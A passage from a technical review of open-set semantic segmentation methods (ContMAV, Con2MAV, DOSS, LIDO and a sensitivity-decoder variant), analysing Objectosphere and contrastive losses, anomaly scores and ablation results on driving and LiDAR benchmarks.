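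The Objectosphere terms work on each pixel separately. They penalise a known pixel if its squared length is below ξ, which ContMAV sets to 1, and a void pixel at any length above zero. The resulting anomaly score for a vector f is:

$$s_{\text{cont}} = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\|f\|^2}{\xi}\right)$$

ContMAV averages the semantic and contrastive scores and flags a pixel if the result exceeds 0.6. For example, a pixel whose vector has a length of 0.3 has a contrastive score of 0.91. If its semantic score is 0.5, the average is 0.71 and ContMAV flags it, but if its semantic score is 0.2, the average is 0.56 and ContMAV does not. Neither decoder can flag a pixel alone, because scores of 1 and 0 average only 0.5.

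The semantic score may be less informative than this suggests. The sum in the exponent averages 19 over the pixels used to compute the means and variances, because each of the 19 logits contributes 1 on average. A known pixel with that sum would get a semantic score of 0.9999. If most known pixels scored this high, the length of the contrastive vector would decide nearly every case.

Having two decoders also makes it easier to sort unknown pixels into new classes, because ContMAV sorts them using the semantic decoder's vectors, and the Objectosphere loss shrinks only the contrastive decoder's vectors.

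### Why the two losses are compatible

The contrastive loss is meant to control the direction of a feature vector and Objectosphere its length. Varvarigos, Giakoumoglou and Stathaki (2026), in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling*, make this division explicit by applying the contrastive loss to normalised vectors and Objectosphere to the raw ones. Normalising a vector divides it by its length, so (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) both become (0.6, 0.8). Changing only the length of a pixel's vector f therefore leaves the contrastive loss unchanged, which means that its gradient has no component along f:

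$$f \cdot \nabla_f L_{\text{cont}} = 0$$

The Objectosphere gradient points along f, so the two gradients are at right angles. A small step on the features that lowers one loss does not change the other. Updating the network's weights to lower one loss can still change the other, because the same weights affect both the length and direction of f. The zero vector's lack of direction causes no conflict on void pixels, because the contrastive loss includes only known classes.

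The separation is less strict in ContMAV's own formula, which normalises the stored class means but not the current averages. Doubling the length of the car vector in the example above would double its similarities to 1.8 and 1.0 and lower its loss from 0.018 to 0.0003. The contrastive loss therefore also favours longer vectors, but only for known classes, where Objectosphere favours them too.

In Sodano and colleagues' experiments, the false positive rate depended strongly on ξ. It was 6.9% at ξ = 1, 18.7% at 0.75 and 55.2% at 1.25. They say that ξ has to be 1 because the contrastive loss places features on a sphere of radius 1, so a larger ξ would make the two losses conflict. Neither form of the contrastive loss places features there, because the normalised form ignores length and the printed form favours vectors longer than 1. The conflict they describe therefore does not explain the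 results, and some of the difference could be variation between training runs.

The vector lengths were roughly as intended. With ξ = 1, 86.5% of the vectors for known pixels had lengths between 0.8 and 1.2, and 79.9% of the vectors for unknown pixels were shorter than 0.4.

### What ContMAV's ablation shows

FPR95 here is the share of known pixels wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to detect 95% of the anomalous ones. These studies also report AUPR, the area under the precision–recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous, so false alarms lower AUPR sharply when anomalies are rare.

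The main ablation used BDDAnomaly, a set of driving images in which trains, motorcycles and bicycles are the unknown classes and the training images contain none of them:

| System | AUPR | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither addition, softmax threshold | 46.9% | 93.9% |
| Contrastive decoder alone | 91.8% | 69.7% |
| Semantic decoder with class means, Gaussian score | 94.2% | 55.8% |
| Both | 96.1% | 6.9% |

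The combination has a low false positive rate even though each part alone has a high one, presumably because the two decoders make different mistakes. But removing the contrastive decoder removes the contrastive loss, the Objectosphere terms and the length score together, so no row separates the effect of Objectosphere from that of the contrastive loss. The closest test is the experiment with ξ. At ξ = 1.25, the full system had about the same FPR95 as a system with no contrastive decoder, and its AUPR was lower, at 83.4%.

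ContMAV's lead over other detectors on this dataset is harder to interpret. The paper reports an AUPR of only 3.7% for MSP, whereas a similar softmax rule reached 46.9% in the ablation, so the two figures probably come from different evaluation procedures. The public SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark, which has a hidden test set of 100 images, allows a fairer comparison. ContMAV had an FPR95 of 3.8% there, the lowest on the leaderboard in January 2024. Its accuracy on known classes in Cityscapes fell only slightly, from 71.1% to 70.8% mean intersection over union (mIoU), which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover together.

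### Objects absent from the void regions

The panoptic successor, Con2MAV, also separates individual objects, so two unknown scooters count as two. A third decoder does this by predicting each pixel's offset toward the centre of its object.

Con2MAV also moves the losses from the logits to the larger feature vector that precedes them. ContMAV's vectors have only one component per known class, which limits how well they can represent new classes. On underwater images with four known classes, mIoU on unknown classes rose from 43.1% to 62.2% after this move, though other parts of the system also changed.

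The new system replaces the average of two scores with a stricter rule that flags a pixel only if both decoders classify it as unknown. The contrastive decoder's cut-off appears to be a length of 1, the length at which the loss stops pushing known vectors outward. That leaves no margin, so if a known pixel's vector has a length of 0.95, only the semantic decoder can prevent a false alarm.

| Test set | ContMAV AUPR | Con2MAV AUPR | ContMAV FPR95 | Con2MAV FPR95 |
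|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | 90.2% | 90.0% | 3.8% | 2.7% |
| BDDAnomaly | 96.1% | 97.9% | 6.9% | 5.8% |
| PANIC, hidden test set | 91.7% | 95.7% | 66.4% | 35.3% |

Con2MAV improves most on PANIC, but its FPR95 there is still about 13 times as high as on SegmentMeIfYouCan. Overlap between void regions and test objects may explain part of the gap. PANIC also has a much wider variety of unknown objects, which Sodano and colleagues consider the main reason for the gap. Comparing the same network on PANIC's validation and test classes would measure the effect of overlap more directly.

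The Con2MAV ablation again removes the whole contrastive decoder. Adding the decoder raised the mIoU on BDDAnomaly's unknown classes from 48.2% to 57.3%, but the ablation doesn't show how much of that gain came from Objectosphere. Con2MAV is also no longer the strongest system at separating unknown objects. On PANIC, it scored 21.6% on a measure that combines finding the objects with outlining them accurately, while the concurrent method Prior2Former scored 52.9%.

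### A centre loss for LiDAR

*A Novel Decomposed Feature-Oriented Framework for Open-Set Semantic Segmentation on LiDAR Data* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the two-decoder design to laser scans. Its system, DOSS, groups points into voxels, which are small cells of 3D space, and labels each voxel. It adds a centre loss, which penalises the squared distance between each voxel's vector and the average vector of its class. The contrastive loss constrains only the class averages, so without the centre loss, individual voxels' vectors could lie far from them.

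DOSS flags a voxel if the largest component of its vector, rather than the vector's length, is below a threshold (0.65 on the nuScenes dataset). The largest component depends on direction as well as length. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) both have length 1, but DOSS would accept the first and flag the second. Objectosphere alone therefore cannot guarantee that DOSS will accept a known voxel.

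The ablation on nuScenes, where the unknown classes were barriers, construction vehicles, traffic cones and trailers, added the losses one at a time:

| Losses | AUPR | AUROC | mIoU, known classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation losses only | 17.0% | 0.277 | 46.6% |
| + Objectosphere | 49.7% | 0.521 | 43.0% |
| + contrastive loss | 50.7% | 0.602 | 57.8% |
| + centre loss | 51.8% | 0.899 | 57.9% |

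Almost all of the gain in AUPR comes from Objectosphere. Nearly half of the gain in AUROC comes from the centre loss and about two fifths from Objectosphere. This may be because Objectosphere gives many unknown voxels very low scores, while the centre loss raises the scores of known voxels that would otherwise mix with the remaining unknown ones.

But the first row is a weak baseline. The segmentation losses train only the semantic decoder, so if the anomaly score in that row came from the other decoder, no loss trained that decoder directly. The plain segmentation network, Cylinder3D, had an mIoU of 57.7% and an AUROC of 0.790 when scored by its maximum logit. Compared with that network, Objectosphere without the other two losses raises AUPR from 7.9% to 49.7% but lowers AUROC to near chance.

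It is also unclear which voxels serve as background. Deng and colleagues say they did not train on data from the unknown classes, but their formula shrinks the features of every voxel outside the known classes. If the training scans still contained unlabeled barriers and traffic cones, the network would have learned to reject the same unknown classes it was tested on.

A separate experiment supports using two decoders. Applying all the losses to a single output made anomaly detection slightly better (an AUROC of 0.910) but reduced the mIoU on known classes from 57.9% to 29.9%.

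### Training without void regions

Mosco and colleagues avoid the problem of overlapping background objects by using no background examples. Their LiDAR system, LIDO, keeps only the half of the Objectosphere loss that lengthens the vectors of known points. Nothing in training shortens the vectors of unknown points, so the method relies on the tendency of trained networks to lengthen these vectors less than those of known points. Vaze and colleagues observed this tendency on CIFAR-10.

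Like ContMAV, LIDO averages two scores. One is the length score, with a threshold of 5 instead of 1 on the squared length. The other multiplies a point's angular distance from the nearest class mean by the entropy of its class probabilities. Detection therefore still depends partly on how uniform those probabilities are, although no loss trains the network to make them uniform. In a version without Objectosphere, adding the entropy factor raised average precision (AP), which also summarizes the precision–recall curve, from 4.9% to 12.9%.

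LIDO's ablation is the clearest test of the Objectosphere term, because it adds the term to a system that already has the contrastive loss. Mosco and colleagues trained on SemanticKITTI, whose scanner has 64 laser beams, and tested on the validation set of STU, a dataset of unusual road objects recorded with 128 beams:

| Training | Score | AUROC | FPR95 | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Objectosphere | Angle and entropy | 0.950 | 26.7% | 12.9% |
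| With Objectosphere | Angle and entropy | 0.927 | 36.6% | 14.8% |
| With Objectosphere | Length alone | 0.882 | 100.0% | 16.7% |
| With Objectosphere | Both | 0.951 | 34.9% | 27.5% |

Adding the Objectosphere loss and its length score more than doubles AP, but it also raises FPR95 by eight percentage points and leaves AUROC unchanged. The points with the highest scores are much more likely to be real anomalies, but the hardest anomalies become even harder to find. A system that must not miss an obstacle might do better without the Objectosphere loss.

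Length alone probably has an FPR95 of 100% because the formula gives a score of exactly zero to any vector with a squared length of 5 or more. If more than 5% of the anomalous points have such vectors, a threshold that catches 95% of the anomalies has to be zero, which flags every point in the scan. Using the length without this cut-off might give a much lower rate. In the combined score, angle and entropy distinguish between points whose length score is zero.

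On STU's test set, LIDO had an AP of 15.0% and an FPR95 of 34.3%, compared with 5.2% and 58.1% for an ensemble of three networks. On the validation set, LIDO's AP was above 40% for points within 20 metres of the scanner but only 0.2% between 30 and 40 metres. But the ensemble did better on nuScenes scans into which Mosco and colleagues had inserted synthetic objects, with an AP of 18.3% against LIDO's 6.8%.

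LIDO loses some accuracy on known classes, but Objectosphere doesn't seem to be the cause. On SemanticKITTI scans with synthetic objects, mIoU fell from 64.8% to 60.7% when Mosco and colleagues added the loss that pulls points toward their class means. It rose to 61.0% with the contrastive loss and 61.2% with Objectosphere.

### A decoder for local irregularities

A partly hidden unknown object may have a feature vector as long as those of known classes. Varvarigos and colleagues therefore add a third decoder to ContMAV's two, a "sensitivity" decoder meant to detect irregular texture and unstable features at three image scales. It learns to separate known pixels from void pixels and from patches pasted into training images, so it is effectively a separate "unknown" output trained on background examples.

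Their length score uses the plain length of the contrastive vector y instead of its square:

$$a = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\|y\|}{\xi}\right)$$

With ξ = 1, a vector of length 0.3 scores 0.7, compared with 0.91 under ContMAV's formula. Both formulas rank pixels in the same order, but their scores contribute differently when averaged with other scores. The final average gives the length and sensitivity scores a weight of one quarter each and the semantic score a weight of one half.

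Before averaging, the system rescales each score within the image so that its lowest value is 0 and its highest is 1. Even in a street scene with no unknown objects, the pixel with the shortest vector would get a length score of 1 if any vector was shorter than ξ. The cut-off for the combined score is therefore strict, at 0.99.

On their version of BDDAnomaly, the three-decoder system had an AUROC of 0.658 and an FPR95 of 64.9%, compared with 0.634 and 67.4% for their reproduction of ContMAV. Adding only the sensitivity decoder improved AUROC by just 0.005 and FPR95 by 1.2 percentage points, so other changes to the training losses probably account for much of the gain. The ablation adds Objectosphere separately, before the contrastive loss, but measures its effect only on known classes in Cityscapes, where mIoU rose from 63.2% to 64.2%.

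The gap between ContMAV's reproduced and original results is a more serious concern than the size of these gains. In the reproduction, ContMAV had an AUPR of 41.8% and an FPR95 of 67.4%, whereas the original paper reported 96.1% and 6.9%. The two evaluations are not strictly comparable, since Varvarigos and colleagues used 1,935 images and the PANIC paper lists 810 for BDDAnomaly, and their training settings also differed. But the gap is large enough that ContMAV's original result on this dataset needs independent confirmation, including the ablation in which the contrastive decoder accounted for most of the drop in false positives.
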